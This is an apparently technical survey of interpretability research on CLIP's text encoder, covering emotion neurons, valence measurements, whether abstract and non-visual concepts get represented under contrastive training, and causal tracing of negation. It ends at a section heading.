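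One neuron, which the team called the "mental illness" neuron, covers a broad category of mental states. It responds to images containing words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy", and to insults such as "psycho". Drugs and sad or stressed faces activate it more weakly. When a labeller sorted images from across the neuron's activation range, the images with the strongest activations all fell into categories of unpleasant mental states. Before the function that removes negative values was applied, the neuron's value was below zero for many pleasant scenes, such as photographs of pets, travel and sport.

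The lower part of that range looks like valence, with sad faces ranking above holiday photographs. The top looks more like the topic of mental health, since "therapy" is not an unpleasant word in the way that "misery" is. A rotten apple could help distinguish the two, because a valence neuron should respond to it and a mental-health neuron should not.

### Emotion words as sums of image neurons

English has many more emotion words than the image encoder has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues asked which combinations of image neurons correspond to each word. They used the simplified last step of the network, in which multiplying a caption's vector $x_{\text{text}}$ by the matrix $W$ gives one weight per image neuron.

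They took their words from the "feeling wheel", a chart of emotions that a therapist's journal published in 1982, and put each one into three prompts. For "bored", these were "i am feeling bored", "Me feeling bored on my face" and "a photo of me with a bored expression on my face". Each prompt produced a list of weights $u = Wx_{\text{text}}$. The team then trained a sparse logistic regression to identify the emotion word from $u$. In its standard form, this is

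$$P(\text{emotion } e \mid u)=\frac{e^{\beta_e\cdot u+c_e}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta_k\cdot u+c_k}}$$

where $\beta_e$ holds one coefficient per image neuron, most of them zero, and $c_e$ is a constant. The neurons with non-zero coefficients make up the published sum for that emotion. The team also removed some neurons by hand, namely those that responded to pairs of letters or words.

Some of the results resemble dictionary definitions. Jealousy is success plus grumpiness, boredom is relaxation plus grumpiness, and surprise is celebration plus shock. "Intimate" is a soft smile plus a heart minus sickness. To see how the last sum works, suppose that its coefficients are 1, 1 and −1, and that three prompts have the following weights (all invented):

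| Prompt | Soft smile | Heart | Sick | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i am feeling intimate" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| "i am feeling caring" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "i am feeling bored" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The score for "intimate" is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4 for the first prompt, 2 for the second and 0 for the third. The negative coefficient on sickness separates "intimate" from "caring". The face neuron raises CLIP's score for pictures of faces, but its coefficient is zero because its weight is the same for every prompt. A published sum therefore lists the neurons that distinguish an emotion from the others on the wheel and omits image neurons that all the emotions share.

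Other sums reflect associations in web captions more than the meaning of the word. "Powerful" includes a lightning neuron, "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, and "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture. Goh and colleagues describe links like the one between "pressured" and Asian culture as concerning. In OpenAI's summary, they also warn that sums like the one for "intimate" show a reductive understanding of the emotion.

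The team also analyzed all the emotion words together with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as a combination of a few patterns, with no negative amounts. Two patterns roughly reproduced valence and arousal. Seven came close to a familiar list of emotions (happy, surprised, sad, bad, fearful, angry and disgusted), except that a group of words about affection, including "loving" and "lonely", replaced disgust.

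### What the sums leave open about text-side neurons

The weights come from the caption's final vector, so the sums show that the text encoder's output distinguishes many emotion words and that these distinctions correspond to combinations of image neurons. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes this correspondence as almost linear and compares it to arithmetic with older word vectors.

None of this requires a text-side neuron for success or grumpiness. The text encoder could use one set of neurons for jealousy and an unrelated set for boredom, and still produce vectors that put weight on the same image-side neuron for grumpiness.

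An ablation could show whether "jealous" and "bored" share the same grumpy part. The researcher would look for a text-side neuron that is active for both words but not for most other emotion words, and then ablate it. If the neuron supplies the grumpy part, the weight of the grumpy image neuron should fall for both words, while the weight of the success neuron for "jealous" should hardly change.

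The result is also limited because all three prompts name the emotion and two mention a face. It provides evidence about emotion words, but not about whether the text encoder distinguishes "ugh, finally" from "yay, finally".

### Valence in CLIP's text encoder

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, measured valence inside the text encoder. They compared the encoder with GPT-2 small, which has a similar architecture and also has 12 layers, but was trained to predict the next word.

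They gave each model single words between a start and an end marker, and recorded the vectors after every layer. Their test, ValNorm, scores a word $w$ by whether its vector is closer to those of a set $A$ of pleasant words or a set $B$ of unpleasant ones:

$$d(w)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

For example, if "sunshine" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.20 to the unpleasant ones, with a standard deviation of 0.08, its score is 1.25. ValNorm then correlates these scores with human ratings of how pleasant each scored word is.

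| Vector | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, at the word | 0.88 (layer 4) | 0.72 |
| CLIP, at the end-of-text token | 0.84 (layer 5) | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, at the word | 0.76 (layer 7) | 0.33 |
| GPT-2, at the end marker | 0.61 (layer 6) | 0.17 |

In CLIP, the correlation at the word itself peaks in an early layer and then declines, but most of it remains through the last layer at the end-of-text token, which supplies the caption's vector. The middle layers seem a good place to start looking for valence neurons.

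The comparison with GPT-2 is harder to interpret. In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors of different words in sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and five of the 768 coordinates account for more than 97% of a vector's length. ValNorm uses cosine similarity, so its results depend mostly on those five coordinates, and it may miss information about valence that GPT-2 holds. Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that other researchers have got better results from GPT-2 by removing the dominant directions, but say CLIP still does better in nearly every case. They call the coordinates "neuron activations", but these are the numbers that pass between layers, not the hidden units of an MLP.

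They also point out that CLIP's training, unlike GPT-2's, is both contrastive and visual, and that their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Chen (2025), in *ROBIN, A TYPE OF CAT*, compared contrastively trained text-only models with the text encoders of contrastive vision-language models on a different task, recognising that one word names a type of another, as "robin" does of "bird". The text-only models generally did better. Pictures may therefore not be the source of CLIP's advantage on valence either, but nobody appears to have run ValNorm on both kinds of model.

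In *Barycentric Guidance*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) filled the prompt "a portrait photo of a … face" with different emotion words and computed CLIP's text embeddings. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first two directions largely reproduced valence and arousal. This result held for several CLIP models and prompt templates, but not for the text-only encoder T5 or for the QwenVL encoder.

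This agrees with the two patterns Goh and colleagues found in the weights on image neurons. Both valence and arousal are visible in faces, though, so the arrangement may partly reflect what happy, furious and sleepy faces look like. Prompts such as "a sad song" would better test whether the arrangement extends beyond appearance. The result also concerns the text encoder's output, not its neurons.

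Arousal may be easier to find in CLIP than in language models, or these prompts may bring it out. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) estimated valence and arousal for single words in a generative language model and compared the estimates with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The paper attributes the lower figure to arousal's dependence on a situation, which a word alone does not supply. That test used words from a general lexicon, whereas Mannering and colleagues used only names of emotions.

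### Emotion units in XLM-R

Researchers could adapt a method from a study of a text-only model. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) examined XLM-R, which was trained on text in 100 languages and then fine-tuned to sort English sentences into neutral, joy, love, anger, fear and sadness. They ran Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian sentences through it and recorded 768 numbers for each sentence from the second-to-last layer, at the position the classifier uses. They call these numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of the layer's output, not MLP hidden units.

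For each language, the team rescaled every unit to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged its values over the sentences with each label. Units whose averages varied widely between labels were candidate emotion units. A few units stood out sharply for sadness, while the variation for joy was spread over many. The team called a unit "polyglot" if its average for an emotion exceeded 0.5 in all four languages, and "monolingual" if it was high in only one. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive units were polyglot, 35% were monolingual, and the rest were only weakly active. Polyglot units were more common for fear and joy than for love.

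Average activations for the same emotion correlated across languages, at 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian and 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch. This is some evidence that the units respond to more than particular words, since the vocabularies barely overlap. But the classifier was not very accurate. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall), averaged over the six labels, ranged from 0.346 for Arabic to 0.439 for Slovenian.

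The fixed threshold of 0.5 may also produce false monolingual units for rare emotions. Suppose a label has nine sentences in one language. The average for a unit unrelated to emotion then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.33, and exceeds 0.5 about 7% of the time. With 100 sentences, this would almost never happen. Shuffling the labels and counting again would show how many units pass by chance.

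In CLIP, a researcher could record the 2,048 hidden units of each layer at the end-of-text token and apply the same steps to captions with emotion labels. CLIP was not trained on such labels, so a unit that passed would be more surprising than one in XLM-R. The researcher could compare photograph captions, social media posts and product listings instead of languages. A unit that responds to sadness in all three would be a better candidate than one that responds to it only in posts.

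Singh and colleagues did not test whether changing a unit's activation changes the classification, but they suggest this as future work. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) ran this test on the MLP in layer 10 of RoBERTa, another text-only model, fine-tuned to recognise emotions. In one test sentence, the writer dislikes horror but enjoys a podcast about horror films. Changing unit 700 alone altered the sentiment the model assigned to this sentence. Changing units 436 and 744 along with it left the sentiment the same, so these two changes apparently offset the first.

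### Emotion, topic or genre

These units may all detect topics or genres rather than emotions. Sad captions are often about funerals and hospitals, happy ones about weddings and birthdays, and annoyed ones are often casual posts. Sad captions will be among those that most activate a neuron that responds to funerals, even if it doesn't respond to sadness. Goh and colleagues partly agree, since they think of CLIP's image neurons as roughly the visual equivalent of topic features.

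The choice of text can affect how strong an emotional dimension appears. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used stories to find directions for emotions in open language models. How well one of the main directions matched arousal depended strongly on which set of stories it used. Stories written by the model Gemma gave a closer match in both models compared, possibly because they contained more language about excitement.

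Labels alone can't answer the sceptic, because emotion and topic go together in ordinary captions. The researcher has to cross them, so that each topic appears with each emotion. Suppose a text-side neuron has these activations at the end-of-text token (invented numbers):

| | "a crying man at a …" | "a smiling man at a …" |
|---|---|---|
| "funeral" | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| "wedding" | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Changing the wedding to a funeral raises the activation by 2.1, whereas changing the smile to tears raises it by only 0.3, so this neuron responds mainly to funerals. A neuron for unhappy people would respond more to the change from smile to tears. The test should include many topics and both word orders ("at a funeral, a smiling man"), because later words may influence the end-of-text token more.

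Comparing texts that differ in mood or genre can help show which of the two a neuron responds to. "ugh, finally home" and "yay, finally home" are both casual posts but differ in tone. "a man arrives home, annoyed" expresses the same feeling as the first but isn't a casual post. A neuron that responds equally to the two posts is probably responding to genre. One that responds only to "ugh, finally home" may be responding to annoyance or just to the word "ugh", which can be tested with complaints that don't contain the word, such as "three hours late again".

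A neuron that passes these tests responds to emotion in some form. A researcher could test whether the encoder uses that response by ablating the neuron and comparing caption vectors. If the neuron represents unhappiness, ablation should bring "a crying man at a wedding" closer to "a smiling man at a wedding" and leave the distance between the wedding and funeral captions about the same. If ablation mainly brings the wedding and funeral captions closer together, the encoder is mainly using the neuron to distinguish the occasions, as the sceptic would expect.

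## What it means for a concept to have no visual counterpart

Captions about sadness often accompany images of sad faces, so a text-side neuron for sadness would have a visual counterpart. Justice has no face, colour or shape, but captions about it often accompany images of courthouses, judges and statues holding scales, and a model trained to match captions with images can use that association. Whether CLIP's text encoder could have a neuron for a concept with no visual counterpart therefore depends on whether associated objects like these count as counterparts.

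### Objects, statistical traces and operators

In the everyday sense, a concept has no visual counterpart when no picture can show the thing its word names. A photograph can show a courthouse, where people seek justice, but not justice itself. The same is true of "freedom", "Tuesday", "profit" and a large part of the dictionary.

A concept has no statistical trace if adding it to a caption makes no difference to which images the caption accompanies. This is a strict condition, and clear examples are hard to find. The choice between "a race begins" and "a race starts" may be one, if people who write "begins" photograph the same races in the same way as people who write "starts". The word "commences" may well leave a trace, because formal words are probably more common on official websites, which use different kinds of pictures.

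Other words mainly modify or connect the words around them. "Without" does not name anything that can be depicted, but "a street without cars" accompanies different images from "a street with cars". Its visual effect also depends on the caption, since "a street without cars" fits images of empty roads and "a man without a hat" fits images of bare heads. "Because" also connects other words, but replacing it with "and" in "the man is wet because it is raining" probably would not change which images the caption accompanies.

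| Word or choice | Depictable object | Statistical trace in images | Acts on other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | Yes | Strong | No |
| "justice" | No | Probably strong | No |
| "begins" instead of "starts" | No | Perhaps none | No |
| "without" | No | Depends on the other words | Yes |
| "because" | No | Perhaps none | Yes |

A neuron for justice would be much less surprising than one for "because", since only the justice neuron would obviously help match captions with images.

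### What concreteness ratings measure

Psychologists have long asked people to rate how concrete words are, and most studies of abstract words in vision-language models rely on these ratings. The largest set comes from *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014). Over 4,000 US residents rated 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with about 25 people per word. The instructions defined a concrete word as one for something people can experience directly through their senses or actions. Someone can explain "couch" by pointing at a couch, but needs other words to explain "justice", the example of an abstract word.

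A word with a low concreteness rating can still have a statistical trace in images. "Gloom" is rated 1.86 and "loving" 1.73, though captions with these words plausibly go with dark scenes and with couples or families. The ratings are also only loosely related to vision. Brysbaert and colleagues compared them with separate ratings of how strongly people experience things through each sense. The correlation was 0.45 for sight, or about 20% of the variation, and −0.26 for hearing. "Deafening" is rated as highly abstract, at 1.41, although it describes how something sounds. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* may be a better starting point for work on CLIP, because it rates 39,707 concepts on six separate senses, including vision.

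People also rated each word on its own, which works poorly for operators. "On" scores 3.25 and "their" 3.34, both above the middle of the scale and far above "gloom". "Can" scores 4.55, presumably because the raters thought of tins, but in a caption it may just as well be a verb. The list contains only words and two-word expressions, so it doesn't cover punctuation or the tone of a sentence.

### The argument against purely non-visual neurons

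There is a simple argument that a search for purely non-visual neurons in CLIP's text encoder will fail:

1. Contrastive training rewards only what helps to match captions with images.
2. A concept with no visual counterpart does not help with that.
3. So the text encoder will not represent such a concept.

If "no visual counterpart" means no depictable object, the second premise is false, as the courthouse example shows. The argument is stronger for concepts with no statistical trace, because the mathematics of the loss supports part of it in that case.

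Take a caption $y$ and a batch of $N$ images. One image belongs to the caption, so it comes from the distribution $p(x\mid y)$ of images that accompany $y$. The others are random images from $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that image $i$ is the right one is

$$P(i)=\frac{p(x_i\mid y)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j} p(x_j\mid y)/p(x_j)}$$

CLIP's own estimate of this probability is $e^{s(x_i,y)}/\sum_j e^{s(x_j,y)}$, where the score $s$ is the cosine similarity multiplied by the learned scale. The average loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, which happens when

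$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}+\text{constant}$$

This half of the loss alone would allow a different constant for each caption, but the other half, in which the model chooses a caption for each image, requires the same constant for all captions. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues state the result for very large batches in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) and credit it to earlier work. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information of the image and the caption.

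Suppose, for example, that 20% of all images are dark, but 80% of images with "gloomy" in their captions are. If we treat all dark images as alike and ignore the constant, the best score for "gloomy" with a dark image is $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4=1.39$. Suppose also that one image in a thousand shows a courthouse, but 30% of images captioned "justice" do. The best score for "justice" with a courthouse is then $\ln(0.3/0.001)=\ln 300=5.70$.

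The abstract word, "justice", gets the higher score because courthouses are rare and the word makes them far more likely. Images that are not dark score −1.39 with "gloomy", and images without a courthouse score −0.36 with "justice". Weighted by how often each kind of image accompanies the word, the average is also higher for "justice", at 1.46 compared with 0.83 for "gloomy". By this measure, an encoder would gain more from learning "justice", even though nobody can photograph justice itself.

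For words with no visual trace, the formula supports the sceptic's argument. If "a race begins" and "a race starts" have the same distribution of images, the best scores for the two captions are identical for every image. Faint traces make little difference either. Suppose showrooms make up 10% of images captioned "couch" and 12% of those captioned "sofa". The average gain from "sofa" relative to "couch" is then about 0.002, roughly 1/400 of the gain from "gloomy", and training may never pick up a difference that small.

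### What the optimum leaves open about neurons

The formula constrains a caption's scores but not the hidden neurons used to compute them. There are at least two ways a neuron could respond to something that doesn't affect the scores.

A neuron can respond to a distinction with no visual counterpart because the distinction is already in the input. The words "begins" and "starts" enter the first layer as different vectors, and later layers have to remove that difference to reach the optimum of the contrastive objective. A neuron in an early layer may therefore still respond to "begins" and not to "starts", but it would be better described as a word detector than as a neuron for a non-visual concept.

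The other possibility is more damaging to the argument, because it shows that a non-visual property can be useful. "Watch" names an object in "a watch on a table" and an action in "people watch a game". The encoder has to distinguish the two to match the captions with the right images, and a neuron that responds to verbs would help. A photograph doesn't show that a word is a verb, and because verbs appear in captions of all kinds, being a verb probably has only a weak statistical link of its own to what images show. A verb neuron would be useful because it helps the encoder interpret other words, and the same could be true of neurons that mark the subject of a sentence or the start of a clause.

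The argument therefore needs a stronger second premise, that the concept doesn't help even as an intermediate step. That would be hard to establish for any concept without knowing how the encoder works. The argument still has some force against neurons for pure differences of wording, which help neither directly nor indirectly.

### Visual stand-ins for abstract words

The number of concepts without a statistical trace may also be small. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP's image encoder and the image-only DINO models recognise abstract concepts through concrete stand-ins. They chose 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture, such as "chemistry", which test tubes can represent, and collected about 200 icons for each. Human judges rated the icons' relevance to their own word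 at 3.86 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.85 for a random word.

To follow the computation, the team trained transcoders, networks that approximate the output of an MLP layer as a weighted sum of learned features. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects came before the abstract concept. For example, an icon for "angry" may contain fire and an upset face. Intervening on the intermediate features confirmed that they play a part in recognising the abstract concept.

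This supports the view that abstract words can have reliable visual associations. But Ding and colleagues left out words such as "truth", which people find both abstract and hard to picture, so we can't tell from their study how many abstract words have a stand-in. Designers also draw icons to convey a concept, whereas most photographs on the web have no such purpose. Concrete words are far more common than abstract ones in OpenCLIP's training captions, so the model may have learned the associations of many abstract words from comparatively few examples.

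The results also provide no direct evidence about text-side neurons. If images of fire and frowning faces accompany "angry", a text-side neuron for anger would help the model match the word to those images. But a neuron that responds to "angry", "furious" and "blazing" could represent the emotion or just what the picture is likely to show.

### When the image contains the word

Images sometimes contain the written word for a concept. Some of the icons Ding and colleagues collected spelled out their label, and the image encoder processed these by a different route, from visual details to text. Web images include posters, book covers and slides with quotations, and CLIP's image encoder can recognize many of the words in them.

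Any word can gain a statistical trace this way, even "because". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lettering "because" appears in one image in 100,000 overall, but in one in 500 of the images whose captions contain the word. The best score for such a caption with an image that shows the lettering is $\ln 200=5.30$, nearly as high as for "justice" with a courthouse. Since 499 of the 500 images don't show the lettering, the average gain is only about 0.009. Training would push the model to represent the word, but much more weakly than it would for "gloomy".

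A neuron that developed to match a word in a caption with the same word in an image could treat "because" as a mere string, and wouldn't need to respond to other expressions of cause, such as "since" or "due to". This weakens lettering as evidence that CLIP represents concepts that can't be depicted. To tell whether a text-side neuron encodes the concept or only the string, one could check whether it responds to paraphrases that rarely appear as lettering.

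### How far training falls short

Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why CLIP's scores only approximate the optimum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and may settle on an imperfect solution, and the vectors have too few dimensions to represent every relationship between captions and images.

To see the second problem, suppose the world contained 1,000 equally common kinds of image, each with its own caption that made that kind much more likely. The table of best scores would have a high number on the diagonal and the same low number everywhere else. Its rank, the number of independent patterns in its rows, would be at least 999, whatever constant one added. A table of dot products between vectors of 512 numbers has rank at most 512, or 513 with the constant, so CLIP could not reproduce the table of best scores exactly. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) also argues that an ideal CLIP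 embedding space is impossible, assuming a world with far more objects, attributes and arrangements than the space has dimensions.

Sceptics and believers can both use this objection. If the encoder has limited capacity, it has to merge some distinctions, presumably starting with those that leave only faint visual traces, which makes neurons for rare abstract concepts less likely. But imperfect training can also preserve differences that optimal training would remove, so "a race begins" and "a race starts" may get slightly different scores even though they mean the same thing.

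The training set is also finite, and most captions probably occur in it only once, each with a single image. An encoder that memorised some of these pairs could use any difference in wording to match captions to images, because "a race begins" and "a race starts" happen to accompany different photographs. A neuron that responded to such a difference would reduce the training loss even though the difference doesn't correspond to any general difference between images, but it would not help with new captions.

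### Experiments on text encoders

If the argument is right, abstract words should affect the text encoder's output less than concrete words do, at least when their associations with images are weak. Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested a similar prediction in *Is BERT Blind?*. They filled the gap in a prompt such as "I see the …" with a noun and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of the filled and unfilled prompts. CLIP has no token for a gap, so they used a fixed token instead. They call the method Stroop probing because they expect a striking word to disturb the encoding of the whole prompt. They then compared the similarities with human concreteness ratings for 14,562 nouns.

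| Text encoder | Training | Correlation with concreteness (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Images and text | 0.634 |
| FLAVA | Images and text | 0.608 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 0.603 |
| ERNIE | Text only | 0.461 |
| RoBERTa-base | Text only | 0.433 |
| BERT-base | Text only | 0.414 |

Among simple nouns, CLIP's most concrete were "pinecone", "splinter" and "chalk", and its most abstract included "fun", "thanks" and "name". BERT's most abstract included "pudding" and "lightning". The comparison is reasonably fair because all the models in the table had the same kind of test, though each figure comes from the prompt that worked best for that model. The result shows that concreteness affects CLIP's caption vectors in a regular way, but the encoder may still represent "fun", since a word that shifts the vector only a little can shift it in a distinctive direction.

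The same study, by Alper and colleagues, is also a source for the claim that CLIP is poor at non-visual language, though its evidence for this is weaker. Given ten options for the missing verb in a sentence from a children's book, CLIP chose correctly 13.4% of the time and BERT-large 91.4%. But the study tested BERT-large by having it predict the missing word, as it does in training, and tested CLIP with Stroop probing. Two text-only models also tested with Stroop probing, SBERT and ERNIE, scored 23.7% and 6.4%, so much of the gap may come from the method. In judging whether a sentence from a film review was favourable, CLIP scored 56.0%, about the same as SBERT at 55.4%, while RoBERTa-large scored 70.3% by predicting words.

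Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of individual words more directly in *Grad-ECLIP*. For a matching image and caption, their method estimates how much each word contributes to the similarity score, using the gradients of the score in the text encoder's attention layers. The most important word in each caption gets a value of 1. They averaged these values for each of the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of MSCOCO captions and found that more concrete words tended to be more important, with concreteness explaining 32% of the variation in importance ($r^2=0.32$).

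Zhao and colleagues argue that this isn't because concrete words are more common in training. They counted words in OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training captions, and found no obvious relationship between a word's frequency and its importance. This evidence is limited because web pages and captions use words at different rates. MSCOCO's descriptions also contain few words like "justice", and their abstract words are more often ones like "of" and "left", so the result may apply more to function words than to abstract ideas.

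In tests on simple scenes of coloured objects, adding a location word, as in "left sphere", did not change the image regions that CLIP relied on. The left side of a picture is visible, so a concept can have a visual counterpart and still have little effect on matching. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that a concept is non-visual.

*Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that concrete words go with higher CLIP scores for both the right image and a wrong one. Those words fitted both images, so a rise in both scores is roughly what we would expect at the optimum. A high score for a concrete word therefore does not necessarily mean that CLIP is better at telling the images apart.

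Some of the evidence that abstract words provide a weak learning signal is partly circular. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) changes one word in a caption and has an image generator edit the picture to match. Changing an abstract word alters the picture only slightly, which the paper suggests gives contrastive training little to learn from. But the generator is a version of Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP text encoders. If the encoders give abstract words little weight, the edited picture will hardly change, whatever real photographs would show. The paper's hypothesis is plausible, but captions with real images would test it better.

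### Whether concreteness has to come from images

CLIP's advantage over BERT may come partly from the wording of captions, not only from seeing pictures. In *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space*, Wu and Bruch (2025) estimated concreteness from captions alone, using embedding models trained only on text. They found the captions closest to each word and scored the word by the share of those captions whose own nearest neighbour was also in the group. "Beach" should score higher than "thing" because it appears in a narrower range of contexts. The scores agreed with human ratings better than those from earlier methods that also needed no rated examples, including some that use images.

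CLIP's text encoder could in principle have picked up the same regularities from its captions, although its loss rewards them only if they help match captions to images. Training a text-only model on CLIP's captions and repeating the test by Alper and colleagues would help distinguish the two explanations.

Training with images doesn't have to weaken abstract categories. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) compared how well word vectors from BERT and VG-BERT, a visually grounded version, group words into categories. It used the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when words lie close to their own category and far from others. From BERT to VG-BERT, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.42 for abstract categories and from 0.52 to 0.62 for concrete ones. Because VG-BERT is a different model from CLIP and the scores describe whole vectors rather than individual neurons, the result is mainly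 a reason to doubt that visual training must displace abstract concepts.

Other recent work, such as *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), compares human ratings with those of generative models that accept images. These models' ratings reflect their language model as well as their visual training, so they help little in understanding a contrastive text encoder.

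### A test for neurons without a visual trace

These experiments measure caption vectors, word importance or learned features, not individual text-side neurons. A simple way to look for neurons that respond to something with no trace in images is to compare MSCOCO captions of the same image. The dataset has about 1.5 million captions for some 330,000 images, and differences between captions of the same image can't come from the image.

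To test whether a neuron's concept is visual, a researcher could average the neuron's activation at the end-of-text token over the captions of each picture. A dog neuron's averages would be high for pictures of dogs and low for the rest. For a neuron that responds to "there is" at the start of a caption, the averages would vary only about as much as if the captions had been shuffled among the pictures. A frisbee neuron would count as visual even though some captions don't mention the frisbee, because its average would still be higher for pictures that contain one.

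A neuron with no more variation than the shuffled captions would only be a candidate for encoding a non-visual concept, because it might instead respond to caption length or a single common word. Testing only on MSCOCO's plain descriptions would also not reveal any neuron for justice or irony, so the researcher would need a second collection with richer language and several captions per image.

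## Negation as a test case

Like "without", the words "no" and "not" don't name anything a photograph could show, but they change which images fit a caption. Training on images therefore favors a text encoder that represents negation, though only weakly for most captions. Suppose that 2% of all images show a dog. The caption "a dog" rules out 98% of images, while "no dog" rules out only 2%. If each caption accompanied exactly the images it is true of, the best scores would be $\ln 50 = 3.91$ for "a dog" and $\ln(1/0.98) = 0.02$ for "no dog". The best score for a negated caption is higher where people expect the object. If 60% of kitchen pictures show a fridge, the best score for "no fridge" among kitchen pictures is $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$.

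Web captions seldom contain negation, because people mostly describe what is in a picture. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* adds that a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", a pair the model could tell apart only by using the word "not". An image with a negated caption may even show the thing the caption negates. For example, a sign that says "no dogs" often has a picture of a dog on it, and the loss rewards the model for matching the caption to that image.

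Studies of negation in CLIP seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure different things. The text encoder's hidden activations may distinguish "no dog" from "a dog" even if the caption's final vector doesn't, and the final vector may distinguish them even if CLIP matches both captions to the same images.

### Tracing "no" through the text encoder

The most detailed study of the hidden activations is *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, by Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024). They used the "existence" part of VALSE, a benchmark that gives a model an image, a correct caption and a wrong caption called a foil. In this part, the caption and foil differ only by the word "no", as in "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". Of the 505 items, 249 have the negation in the foil and 256 have it in the correct caption.

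Causal tracing is easiest with two sentences of equal length, so the team inserted "some" into plural sentences without a negation ("There are some giraffes") and dropped 15 items that didn't fit the pattern. CLIP scored the correct caption higher than the foil on 68.6% of the remaining 490 items, compared with 50% for guessing. The team measured the model's confidence as $d = S_c - S_f$, the similarity of the image to the caption minus its similarity to the foil. The tracing results come from only the 153 items with $d$ above 1. Another 295 were ambiguous, with $d$ between −1 and 1, and 42 were clearly wrong.

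When the negation is in the foil, causal tracing works as follows:

1. Run both sentences through the text encoder and record the activations at every layer and position.
2. Run the sentence without negation again, but at one layer and one position, insert the activations recorded from the negated sentence.
3. Let the encoder finish, and compute the new similarity $S^*$ to the image.
4. Divide the change by the original difference, which gives the causal tracing effect:

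$$\mathrm{CTE} = \frac{S_c - S^*}{S_c - S_f}$$

5. Repeat this for every layer and position, and average over the items.

Suppose a giraffe photo scores 24 with "There are some giraffes." and 22 with "There are no giraffes." If the insertion lowers the score from 24 to 22.6, the effect is 1.4/2, or 0.7, so that one position at that layer accounts for 70% of the drop caused by "no". When the caption contains the negation, the two sentences swap roles.

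The table gives the average effects at selected layers, where layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

| Negation in | Position | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | "no" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Foil | First token of the noun | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Foil | Full stop | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
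| Foil | End-of-text | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Caption | "no" | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Caption | First token of the noun | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Caption | Full stop | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Caption | End-of-text | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The first and last columns follow from the design, because replacing "some" with "no" at layer 0 turns one sentence into the other, and after layer 12 only the end-of-text token affects the output. The finding is in the columns between them. Much of the effect stays at "no" up to layer 3. At layer 4, the effect at "no" drops sharply, and an effect appears at the full stop and the end-of-text token. By layer 10, most of the effect is at the end-of-text token.

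Surprisingly, a neuron can respond to negation at the full stop, which comes late enough to hold information about the whole sentence. If a neuron is active at only some full stops, researchers should check whether the sentences where it is active contain a negation.

The effects at one layer need not add up to 1. When the caption contains a negation, the four values at layer 4 add up to 1.12, so different positions carry some of the same information.

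The noun matters more when the negation is in the caption, and Quantmeyer and colleagues cautiously suggest that this is because CLIP has to check the entire image to confirm that something is absent. But the text encoder never receives the image, so it processes "There are no people." the same way whichever label the sentence has. The difference more likely comes from the sentences and images in the two halves of the data, or from how the image vectors respond to the same change in the caption.

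### The attention heads that pick up "no"

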